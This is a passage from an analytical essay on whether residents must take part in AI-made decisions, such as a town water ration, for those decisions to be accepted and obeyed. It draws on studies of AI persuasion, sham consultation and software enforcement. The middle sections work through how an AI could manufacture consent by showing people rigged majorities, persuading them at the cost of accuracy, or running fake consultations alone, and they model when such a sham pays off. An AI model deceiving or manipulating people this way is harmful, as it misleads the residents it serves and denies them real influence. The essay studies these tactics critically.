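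People may also agree with an AI more sincerely than they agree with other people. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which participants learned the answers of a human group, an AI, or an AI that gave reasons. The researchers then measured how far participants' own answers were from the suggested ones. The average distance was 1.12 with the human group, 1.56 with the AI, and 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons. The result for the AI that gave reasons was not reliably different from the result for the human group.

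In the human group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed sharply from what they wrote on their own forms, compared with under 3% in both AI groups. So the human group got people to say things they did not believe, which is compliance without acceptance, while those who followed the AI mostly seem to have meant what they said. These were opinions about dilemmas, and people lose nothing by agreeing with an AI's reasoning.

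Studies of social media can come closer to measuring real obedience, because platforms use software to take down posts and can see whether the user breaks the rules again. In *Online Content Moderation*, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) ask whether Tyler's theory of fair procedure applies in this setting. Gonçalves et al. cite some evidence that it does, a 2021 study by Tyler and colleagues in which people who thought a platform treated them more fairly broke fewer of its rules later. This doesn't show how fair users think a machine's decisions are.

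People seem to prefer AI for one job, which is upholding moral rules that others have already made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found across five studies that consumers rated an AI more highly than a human in this role. Consumers assumed that the AI had no ulterior motives, whereas a human inspector might want money or an easy life. Theiss-Morse's respondents wanted the same quality in politicians. Residents might therefore welcome an AI that checked compliance with a ration they had voted for, but object to one that set the ration. However, the participants in the five studies were judging companies and did not have to obey anybody.

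### Public revolts against automated decisions

People who have protested against automated decisions have usually had several grievances. After the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades. The model adjusted teachers' estimates based on each school's past results and lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Students marched against "the algorithm". Four days after the results came out, the government gave them the grades their teachers had proposed.

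Protesters blamed the algorithm in their slogans, but when the government switched to teachers' grades, it changed the results as well as who decided them. Teachers' grades were higher, so students had a reason to prefer them even if they had no view about algorithms. Students also complained that the model judged them by the record of earlier pupils at their school and that they had no clear way to appeal, but nobody demanded that students help set the grades. The regulator published rules for some appeals that weekend and withdrew them within hours.

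Resistance to Australia's Robodebt scheme took much longer to succeed. The government compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with an average calculated from their annual tax records, so anyone with irregular work could seem to have hidden earnings. Recipients were then sent a debt notice and had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who did not lawfully owe it. Recipients began to protest publicly soon after the scheme expanded in 2016, but it ran until November 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that a debt of this kind was unlawful.

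The false debts came from simple arithmetic, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same ones. People fought the debts and having to disprove them on their own. The contrast with the exam grades also shows that resistance depends heavily on who is affected. The students all received their results on the same morning, and many had parents whom ministers listened to. People on benefits received their letters separately, and many paid without disputing the debt.

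The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and often demanded the full amount back, which ruined some families. An algorithm helped choose which claims to check, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials applied harsh repayment rules, and the courts upheld them for years. A lawyer, several journalists and two members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Few of the parents could have objected to the algorithm at the time because they did not know about it, but they did object to the repayment demands and to officials and courts that would not listen.

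American job applicants have used the law too. Wang and colleagues mention a federal claim of age discrimination over automatic rejections, which the employer settled in 2023. They also mention a 2024 complaint that alleged race and disability discrimination in hiring tests. These cases depend on which applicants were disadvantaged, and an applicant could bring a similar claim against a prejudiced manager.

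Albania is the clearest case of opposition to the AI itself. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella a minister, with the job of ridding public contracts of corruption. Opposition members of parliament disrupted the session that included Diella's video address, and they argued that the constitution requires ministers to be people. The government won its vote and kept Diella. The opposition would probably have fought any minister Rama chose, so this is weak evidence that Albanians in general reject AI rule.

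Diella's appeal was that software could not take a bribe. But in December 2025, a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed it, as part of an investigation into rigged tenders. The case gave Albanians who had been willing to trust Diella with public contracts a reason to distrust the people who ran it.

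## Can acceptance be produced without real influence?

A council that fears resistance to the AI's water ration could try to win people over without changing the ration. It could hold hearings after settling the matter in private, or explain the ration so well that people come to accept it. It could have AI models answer for the residents and present the answers as the town's view. Or it could have a persuasive AI talk to each household until most of them wanted the ration. Engineered acceptance is acceptance that an authority deliberately produces without giving anyone influence over the decision. If it lasts and people comply, then the fourth premise of the argument from acceptance, that nothing easier can replace taking part, is false.

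### Hearings that come too late

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley ran the best-known test in 1990. An experimenter set a goal for students to work towards. Some students could give their views beforehand, some only once the goal was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The late speakers' ratings fit the relational account, in which a hearing shows people that they count, better than Thibaut and Walker's view that people want a hearing to protect their interests. The gap between early and late speakers suggests that hope of influence mattered as well.

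Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) give that hope more weight in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*. They found that having voice makes people think they will get what they want. If so, a hearing wins goodwill partly by raising people's expectations, which a council that has already set the ration will disappoint.

The Swedish classroom experiments also showed that people can think a procedure fair without accepting its result. *Do Open Comment Processes Increase Regulatory Compliance?*, by Morgan, Mason and Shupp, reports more encouraging results for compliance. It used a public goods game to imitate farm programmes that consult the people they regulate. Players who went through an open comment process, which gave them no vote, were less likely to break the rules, broke them by smaller amounts and put more into the common fund. But their compliance also declined faster, so the benefit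 may be temporary.

Over a ten-year drought, the speed of that decay could determine which ration does better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imposed ration starts at 60% compliance and loses one point a year, while a ration with a comment period starts at 72% and loses four. Compliance is equal in the fifth year, and over the whole drought the imposed ration yields 555 units of value against 540. The council could hold a new comment period every year, but each one would give residents another chance to notice that their comments never change anything.

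### Giving reasons instead of a say

Explaining a decision involves no pretence, and there is good evidence that it helps people accept the decision. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether workers try harder for goals they helped to set. Latham had found in his experiments that they don't, and Erez had found in hers that they do. The two designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988.

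They began by looking for differences between their earlier studies. SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists five:

- Latham had used tasks that seemed important, such as real jobs, while Erez had used simulated ones.
- Erez's participants set goals in groups of five or six, and Latham's did so one to one with a supervisor or experimenter.
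- Latham gave instructions in a friendly way and said that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez simply told people what score to reach.
- Half of Erez's participants had set a goal of their own before receiving another one, and may have felt misled.
- Erez worked in Israel, which is more collectivist than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

After four experiments, researchers who had disagreed about whether participation in goal setting improves performance agreed that goals a manager assigns and justifies ("tell and sell") are as effective as goals set together. Most of the other differences between their studies had little effect, or changed how committed people felt but not how well they performed. Participation had looked better in earlier studies largely because it was compared with curt orders.

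A fair test of the residents' meetings should therefore compare them with a well-explained ration, not with a bare notice. Comparing the folders with the pressers at the Harwood factory is like comparing the meetings with a notice. The dispute was about effort, however, and the people in these experiments lost nothing by accepting a goal. An orchard owner can understand why the aquifer needs the water and still pump at night, because the reasons for the ration don't reduce what he loses by obeying it.

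### A majority chosen to match the result

An authority can also show people who disagree with a decision why others support it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and tested it on people who had just been on the losing side of a decision. They wanted to improve deliberation at a scale citizens' assemblies cannot reach, but their design is also the clearest demonstration so far of how an AI could manufacture consent.

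The participants were 181 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, with a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. About a week earlier, an AI with a synthetic voice had interviewed about half of them for around 45 minutes each about their lives and views on work. Everyone then voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestically before considering foreign applicants.

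About half the participants then saw a chart of people the AI had interviewed. A language model had used each interview to predict how much that person would support the proposal, and the chart placed people by these predictions. Participants opened at least three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support, and heard recordings of those people describing their experiences. They rated how connected they felt to each speaker and guessed how the speaker would vote. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes. The other participants went straight from voting to the result.

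The result always went against the participant's view. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage learned that it had failed, and opponents learned that it had passed. To make this believable, the researchers chose which interviewees appeared on each participant's chart so that average support matched the result the participant was about to see.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Because of how the researchers set up their analysis, the middle column describes people the AI had not interviewed.

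| Outcome | Seeing the chart and profiles | Being interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | No reliable effect |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | No reliable effect |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 (*p* = .06) | No reliable effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 (*p* = .06) | 0.51 |
| Sense of having learned about the topics | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Participants' trust in the decision increased substantially, even though their support for the policies did not change. The effect on their willingness to abide by the decision was half as large and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. As in the Swedish experiments, opinions of the process changed more than willingness to go along with the result.

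The interview gave people more chance to express themselves than anything else in the study. It made them feel heard, but it did not reliably make them trust the decision or want to abide by it. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect. Seeing the profiles raised trust by 0.71 among people who had only voted, but by about 0.18 among people who had also given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested in the process and took defeat harder. On these figures, a council that wanted to gain trust with the least effort would show residents profiles of a few sympathetic neighbours and skip the interviews.

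The researchers later talked to 22 participants by video. One who had not seen the chart called the process a black box and suspected that it was rigged. Some who had seen it also wondered whether the percentages were real, and one decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had selected the mix of people to fit the result, so the real voices made a false majority more convincing.

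The researchers had a good reason for this deception, since they could not study losers without making people lose. A government with the same software could deceive people about real decisions, showing every opponent of the ration a town that appears to back it. This would be harder outside the laboratory, because two farmers who compared screens would soon find that they had been shown opposite votes. The people in the study were also judging simulated decisions that would never affect their wages. And the comparison group received almost no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the voices did more than an honest page of reasons would have.

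### Letting AI models stand in for citizens

The predictions on the chart matched what the interviewees had said about the policies 82% of the time. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI models of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The models reproduced each person's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. With models this accurate, an AI could simulate a vote among residents every day without asking them anything.

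Whether such a vote is a sham depends on how the council uses it. If the council has already decided and uses the models to produce a majority, the residents have no influence. If it changes the ration when the simulated residents object, the real residents' views influence the result, much as they would through an opinion poll, though no resident does anything to exert that influence. At 82% accuracy, the models would predict the wrong position for 1,800 people in a town of 10,000. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but the total would be wrong if the models consistently made wrong predictions about one group, such as farmers who say little about their private affairs. Fulay and colleagues let people dispute their predicted positions, but residents could not do this if the simulation ran without their knowledge.

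Neither experiment tested whether people accept a decision made by their simulated selves. Other research suggests that some people are reluctant to let AI even organise a discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 Germans about deliberation run by either people or an AI. Respondents were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse, mainly if they already had doubts about AI. Participants in Fulay and colleagues' follow-up interviews wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions, not to make the final decision. Some feared it would distort what they had said.

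In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had a language model write statements that summed up the views of small groups of British people. Members preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. But they could criticise the draft and the AI revised it in response, so they were still taking part, with the AI writing up their views.

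People faked public participation before these models existed. In 2017 the American communications regulator invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The New York attorney general's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, mostly using real people's names without permission, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it under invented names. The regulator had gone ahead with the repeal, and exposing the fake comments did not reverse it. The case gives little support to the idea that faking a consultation leads to the decision being overturned, though few members of the public had to obey the repeal or could easily resist it.

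### Changing what people want

In the Swedish experiments, what people wanted affected their acceptance much more than the procedure did, which implies that persuasion should be the most powerful method of producing acceptance. Based on the figures from the travellers in Gothenburg, the council would match the effect of a referendum by converting 0.097 / 0.397, or about 24%, of the residents from opponents to supporters.

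Conversational AI can now measurably change people's opinions. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. With the most persuasive combination of training and instructions, a conversation of a few minutes moved opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found smaller effects where opinions were already firm. Before the 2024 American election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

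When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month, only 36% to 42% of the original change remained. If conversions faded at the same rate, the council would have to win over about 60% of the town to have 24% still on its side a month later. It could also repeat the conversations, since conversations with an AI cost very little. Persuasion can last longer when it corrects a belief about facts. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and that the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

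Accuracy therefore matters for durability as well as for honesty. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the models persuaded mainly by including a lot of information in their arguments, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A council that tuned its AI only for persuasion would probably spread false claims about the aquifer, which any hydrologist could check. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, whereas a busy farmer can end the conversation. Nobody in these experiments had to act on their new opinion by giving up water.

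### When people see through it

Giving people a say can make them resent a bad result more than if they had had none. Robert Folger, a psychologist who studied reactions to unfair pay in the 1970s, called this the "frustration effect". Later research linked it to procedures that already look suspect and to learning that others also think the result unfair. Both are likely in a town where people can discuss the decision with each other. Participants interviewed in Fulay and colleagues' study may have shown a mild form of the effect. One said that if a vote went their way the organisers "must have listened", but that otherwise they would not feel heard.

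The same thing happens at work, where managers often have to consult workers whether or not they intend to listen. A worker at a textile printing factory told researchers that everything was more or less arranged before anyone asked for opinions. Another team surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation about whether they could speak up and whether their managers used what they said. The opportunity to speak did less to encourage employees to voice ideas when they thought managers ignored them, and employees who voiced fewer ideas reported more conflict in their teams.

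This is weaker evidence against sham consultation than it sounds. The survey was done only once, so employees who seldom speak may have had little chance to find out that their managers would listen. It shows that the benefit of voice shrinks as people come to doubt it, but not that a sham is worse than no consultation. The 14 managers who answered the survey also admitted to ignoring staff somewhat more than the staff supposed (2.5 against 2.1 on a seven-point scale). With so few managers the gap means little, but if it is real, some of the sham was going unnoticed, and the researchers accept that an unnoticed sham probably benefits an organisation.

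People who put real work into a consultation are harder to fool than people who did not take part. In 2019 France brought together 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". The citizens worked on the proposals for about nine months. When they met again in early 2021, they gave the government's use of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. They knew the proposals well enough to see exactly what was missing. The millions of people who had not taken part did not, so a government that cares only about acceptance might be willing to anger the 150 who had.

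### Dissent that stays hidden

Even when a consultation seems to have succeeded, people's apparent acceptance may be insincere. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes preference falsification, in which people under social pressure express views they do not hold. Because each person sees only what others say in public, everybody, including the ruler, can overestimate how much support there is.

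Kuran used this idea in 1991 to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. His example can be applied to ten farmers who all secretly hate the ration. Each will protest openly once a certain share of the ten is already protesting, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%.

1. The farmer who needs nobody else protests, which makes 10%.
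2. The next two each need 20%, so they stay quiet, and the council sees one crank and nine contented farmers.
3. An inspector insults one of those two, who will now join in at 10%. That makes 20%.
4. The other one who needed 20% joins, which makes 30%, and each new protester brings in the next.
5. Nine farmers are protesting, although only one of them changed his mind about anything.

A town that had counted on the farmers' goodwill would lose nearly all of it in a week. Engineered acceptance is especially vulnerable to such a sudden loss, because people in a consultation designed to display agreement learn that the council wants to hear agreement, and may hide their objections. In the experiment on AI and moral dilemmas, many people in the human group likewise said aloud what they did not believe.

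Kuran's argument applies less to people the AI has really persuaded, because they have no hidden opinion to reveal. In that same experiment, people who followed the AI mostly seemed to mean it. AI could also help a council find out what people think. Some of Fulay and colleagues' participants found the AI interviewer easier to talk to than a human who might judge them, though others avoided sensitive subjects because they doubted their answers would stay anonymous. A council also can't use the theory to work out how much danger it is in. The ten farmers look the same from outside whether the second one needs 20% or 10%, and Kuran concluded that revolutions of this kind will keep surprising people.

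### Whether it matters how acceptance came about

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because an authority can give people the signs of standing they value while keeping the influence for itself. This makes people easier to govern well, but also easier to exploit. For example, the participants who heard strangers' voices trusted decisions more, even though they could only cast a vote that could not count. The Swedish results suggest one limit to this danger. If a real hearing does little to make people accept a policy they dislike, a fake one will not do much either.

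The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), a collection of political essays, that a state must offer a justification of its power to each person it rules. He added that a person's acceptance of the justification does not count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. On this view, a council that used its control of the town's schools and newspapers to make residents admire it could not cite their admiration as proof of its right to rule.

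Williams knew that almost every belief has some connection with power, and that it is hard to say when power "produced" one. *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) proposes testing whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. This test separates the council's methods fairly well. Residents who learned that they support the ration because the council showed them accurate well readings would have no reason to change their minds. Those who learned that the council had fixed the ration before the hearing would lose their reason for thinking the hearing fair. People who had seen Fulay and colleagues' chart might stop believing that most people had voted the other way, but keep their new respect for the strangers they had heard, whose stories were true. The hardest case is someone who came to like the ration only because it was inevitable, since they might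 not care when they learned this.

Williams, however, was describing normative legitimacy, while the argument from acceptance depends only on perceived legitimacy. Manufactured belief supplies that as well as any other belief does, for as long as it lasts. Someone who judges procedures purely by their consequences must therefore count engineered acceptance and value it by its results, such as how much water it saves.

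A consequentialist can still object to winning acceptance by deception. Some consequentialists measure welfare by whether people get what they would want if they were well informed. On that view, a resident may be no better off for liking the ration if the AI misled them into liking it. Consequentialists who assess general policies instead of single acts can add that a council able to win consent for a good ration by trickery could also win it for a bad one. But neither argument requires that residents have any influence, because both allow the council to explain the ration honestly and then impose it.

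The remaining objection is the risk of exposure, which can be added to the earlier model. Suppose the AI's rule is worth 100 if everyone follows it, and a sham hearing raises compliance from 60% to 75%. If somebody exposes the sham, compliance falls to 45% from the following year until the end of a ten-year drought. The chance of exposure is the same every year. How much risk the council can accept depends on what it could have achieved honestly.

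| Honest alternative | Compliance (illustrative) | Yearly chance of exposure below which the sham does better |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the ration | 60% | About 17% |
| Impose it and explain it well | 70% | About 4% |
| Put it to a vote that it wins | 74% | Under 1% |

Deception looks attractive only when compared with an order without an explanation. If the council can explain its decision, even a small risk of exposure is enough to rule out the sham. This argument gives only weak support for participation in particular, because in the table winning a real vote brings only four points more than a good explanation, and the residents might reject the ration.

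Technology also changes the risk of exposure. A fake consultation used to need clerks who knew about it and could expose it. An AI could run one alone, writing a different and thoughtful reply to every household. Residents could use their own AI, though, to compare the replies and look for signs that nothing they wrote had made a difference. If concealment gets easier faster than detection does, the consequentialist case against the sham weakens, but Williams's objection is unaffected.

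## Can enforcement built into software replace willing compliance?

Instead of trying to win its residents over, a council could fit every well with a valve that closes once the farm has used its ration. The third premise of the argument from acceptance, that good results depend on willing compliance, would then seem false, because nobody would have to be willing. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig popularised the slogan "code is law" for this idea in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). A program that blocks the copying of a film regulates people much as a law against copying does, except that it works whether or not anyone chooses to obey. Lessig meant the slogan partly as a warning, because companies write much of the code and the people who live under it rarely have a say.

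Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, calls this kind of enforcement technological management. One of his examples is a golf cart that stops by itself when a player tries to drive it where carts may not go. A sign asking players to keep off depends on their consideration for others, and a camera depends on their fear of the club's committee, but the cart works without either.

### Blocking a breach or punishing it

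Enforcement in code can make a breach impossible, as the valve does, or it can detect and punish breaches automatically, as a meter does if it reports excess pumping and triggers a fine. The valve works even on people who do not know the rule or do not care about money, while a fine works only if the farmer fears it and somebody can collect it. But in an emergency such as a barn fire, a fine lets the farmer pump the extra water he needs and dispute the bill later, whereas the valve would stop him.

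People can also sometimes get round software that blocks them. Film studios encrypted DVDs to prevent copying, but in 1999, about three years after the first discs went on sale, a Norwegian teenager helped publish a program that broke the encryption. A farmer who cannot force the valve may be able to drill another well, so the council would still need a way to catch people who get round the block.

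A simple condition describes when someone keeps a rule that they are able to break. Let *p* be the chance that the authority catches a breach, *F* the penalty, *g* the gain from breaking the rule, and *m* the person's motive to obey for its own sake, whether it comes from morality, loyalty or belief in the authority's right to rule. If *F*, *g* and *m* are all in money, the person complies when

*p* × *F* + *m* > *g*

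Suppose a night of illegal pumping is worth $400 to an orchard owner and the fine is $1,000. If an inspector comes one night in twenty, the expected fine is $50, so the owner keeps to the ration only if obeying is worth more than $350 to him in itself. A meter that catches 98 breaches in 100 raises the expected fine to $980, and he complies even if obeying is worth nothing to him in itself. He would comply even if he hated the council enough to value defying it at $500, because 980 − 500 is still more than 400. Hearings, votes and explanations work by raising the value he places on obeying, so with the meter in place they would not change what he does at this pump.

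Now suppose he notices a leak in a buried pipe on his land that supplies his neighbours. Reporting it would cost him a morning, worth $50, and nobody will ever know that he saw it. The chance of being caught is zero, so the size of the fine makes no difference. He reports the leak only if *m* is more than $50. A good deal of useful conduct is like this:

- Honest reporting of what only one person knows, such as a leak, a near miss at work or a payment in cash.
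- Effort beyond the minimum that a supervisor can measure.
- Care, as when a nurse notices that a patient has stopped eating.
- Initiative, such as working out how to grow the same crop with less water.

In taxation, detection works very well where it exists, and goodwill is a poor substitute for it when people have a lot to gain. The American tax authority estimates that people misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, and about 55% of the income that nobody else reports.

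The town's choice therefore depends on how much of the ration's value comes from conduct that devices can cover. Suppose that devices secure 99% compliance with either rule wherever they reach. Elsewhere, as in the earlier illustration, 80% of residents follow their own rule, worth 85, and 60% follow the AI's imposed rule, worth 100. If *s* is the share of the value that devices cover, the imposed rule produces 99*s* + 60(1 − *s*) and the residents' rule 84.15*s* + 68(1 − *s*). The imposed rule does better once *s* passes about 35%. But if residents resent the devices so much that only 40% follow the imposed rule where no device reaches, the threshold rises to about 65%, so the council also needs to know how enforcement affects willing compliance.

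### When control destroys goodwill

Economists say that control "crowds out" goodwill when it weakens people's own reasons for doing what a rule requires. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had students play worker and employer. The worker had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the employer received two points for each. Before the worker chose, the employer could require a minimum of 10 or set no minimum. Workers gave about 23 points on average when the employer set no minimum and about 17.5 when the employer set one. Many took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave little more than they had to.

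Later experiments have made this effect look smaller. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people and found the same resentment, but it was usually too weak to cancel what the employer gained by setting a minimum. When another 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, resentment did outweigh the gain. People seem more willing to punish control when doing so doesn't reduce their earnings, which is a reason for caution about surveys on the subject.

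Resentment can also worsen the parts of a job that nobody checks. Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder hired students to identify the origin of euro coins, and told some of them that they would check the work and deduct pay for mistakes. The checks improved accuracy only when the deductions were harsh. Whatever the deductions, the checks made workers more likely to return the coins late, but not to steal them. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) cites this as one of several studies in which monitored work got better and unmonitored work got worse. Some of this could happen without resentment, because people with limited time will spend it on the work that is checked.

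The largest body of evidence on public rules comes from Germany. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, asked the same 2,018 people three times between spring 2020 and May 2021 whether they would agree to a COVID-19 vaccination. When vaccination was voluntary, 3.3% refused every time, but 16.5% refused every time if the government made it compulsory and checked. Three quarters of this second group had been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily in at least one survey. By the summer of 2021, when most willing people had already come forward, a mandate would have done much less damage, as the surveys suggest that about as many undecided people would have moved towards vaccination as against it.

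In April 2022 the same researchers put similar questions about climate measures to 3,306 Germans. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, report that 63% agreed with heating their living room to no more than 21°C if the government strongly recommended it, but only 25% if the government enforced it. Across five climate measures and five COVID measures, opposition to enforcement ranged from about a fifth of people for masks to three fifths for limits on eating meat. The drop in agreement under enforcement was about 50% larger for climate measures than for COVID measures. People who described themselves as altruistic agreed more with the voluntary versions, and their agreement fell more under enforcement, as one would expect if control destroys existing goodwill.

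The questions were about whether people felt all right doing these things themselves, not whether they would obey, so the surveys are a fair measure of *m* but a poor guide to what happens at a metered well. The effect also varied with people's beliefs. Among those convinced that masks and travel limits worked, enforcement raised agreement. For limits on heating and meat, which affect people's homes and bodies, believing in the measure did not help. Two messages that the researchers expected to soften the reaction, one about penalties for people who did not do their part and one about a shared moral duty, had almost no effect.

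Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should give up mandates. They describe a city that temporarily bans petrol cars, which annoys people and weakens their wish to drive something greener. But the ban also brings in enough electric cars to make charging stations profitable and the cars cheaper, so people keep buying them after the ban ends. An enforced water ration could work the same way if it pushed farmers to buy drip irrigation, because farmers who have bought the equipment save water by using it, whatever they think of the council.

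### When enforcement builds goodwill

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) tested whether enforcing a rule in one place changes behaviour in another that the rule does not cover. In groups of four, 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich played two identical games side by side for 20 rounds. In each game, a player had 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Some groups played both games without rules. Others played one game without rules and the other under a rule that took all of a player's income from that game if the player put in less than a minimum.

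When the researchers set the minimum at 20, players obeyed it 99.6% of the time. They also put about 3.4 points more into the free game than players who had no rule in either game, which is 30% of the increase in the enforced game. Contributions to the free game still declined over time, but from a higher level. The gain came from people who would have contributed something anyway, and people who would have given nothing did not start giving.

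In further groups, members voted on the minimum in every round, and the lowest vote became the rule. The gain in the free game was almost the same, at 3.1 points, so choosing the rule did not make people more generous where the rule did not apply. The gain grew over time as groups voted for higher minimums, but it also grew in other groups when the researchers imposed the same rising minimums without a vote. This is evidence against a democracy premium in behavior the rule does not cover.

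After the rule was removed, people who had played under it expected more from others and were more willing to match what others gave, even with strangers. The American Economic Association's *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021), a summary of the published study, adds that the extra cooperation did not lead to more trust when the same people later played trust games.

These experiments differ from Falk and Kosfeld's in who benefits from control. Falk and Kosfeld's employer restricted one worker for the employer's own gain, while the rule in the game with two funds bound everyone equally and protected each player from the others' selfishness. A water ration is closer to that rule, as long as the farmers think it also binds the council's friends. Control may also do less harm when it comes from an impersonal rule, as it did in an experiment described in *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned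 Monetary Incentives*. Software that treats every well alike has an advantage here over an inspector who visits some farms more than others.

If meters did not change the residents' goodwill, the imposed rule in the illustration would match the residents' rule with devices covering only 35% of what matters. If meters raised voluntary compliance with the imposed rule above 68%, that rule would do better than the residents' rule at any level of coverage, unless meters also raised compliance with the residents' rule.

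### Facebook as a government by software

Online platforms are the largest test so far of rule by software. Facebook has around three billion users, and programs decide in seconds whether many of their posts may stay up. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West studied 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023). Facebook's software scored how likely a comment was to break the rules and acted on those above a cut-off. The researchers compared comments just above the cut-off with those just below it, which differed little except in what the software did to them.

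In one study, when software deleted a comment, its writer broke the rules less often afterwards. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, other people did too. The effect on rule-breaking lasted longer than the effect on how much the writer commented, so people seem to have learned to keep the rule without giving up on the site. Hiding a comment, which its writer may not notice, had little effect. None of these people had a say in the rules. But the study counted only the rule-breaking that the same software caught, so it would have missed people who learned to evade the software. Users of several platforms now write "unalive" for "kill" because they think filters look for the ordinary word.

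Facebook also let its users vote on its rules. In February 2009 it changed its terms of use, and many users thought the change meant the company would own their photos and messages permanently. After protests, it went back to the old terms and promised users a vote on any future change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company only if 30% of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind the company | What voters wanted | What Facebook did |
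|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new terms of use | About 666,000 | About 60 million | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012, new rules on data | About 343,000 | About 270 million | 87% for the old rules | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012, ending the votes | About 669,000 | About 300 million | 88% for keeping the votes | Ended them |

Turnout in Facebook's user votes never reached half of one per cent. After the company abolished the votes, monthly users rose from about 1.06 billion at the end of 2012 to 1.23 billion a year later. This is strong evidence that someone who governs through good software can take away people's formal say without provoking resistance, but weaker evidence that people did not want a say. The threshold of 300 million votes made voting nearly pointless, many users probably never heard about it, and anyone who left the site also left their friends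 there.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later offered something closer to fair procedure than to participation. Its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that began hearing cases in 2020, reviews some decisions to remove posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks that imitating a court in this way can justify how a platform moderates speech but cannot explain why a private firm should hold that power. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the board later complained that the company had acted hastily.

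Platforms also depend on work that software doesn't compel. Unpaid volunteers run Reddit's discussion groups, and in June 2023 they closed thousands of them to protest new charges for outside apps. Reddit threatened to replace moderators who kept their groups shut. Most groups reopened within weeks, and the charges stayed. Reddit benefited greatly from the volunteers' goodwill, but other people were willing to take their place.

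### Cameras that people smash

Speed cameras save lives, but their benefit fades within a short distance. *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (Cheng Keat Tang, 2017) found fewer and less serious crashes near cameras in Great Britain. It also found signs of more crashes further away, possibly because many drivers slowed down only near the camera and then sped up to make up the time.

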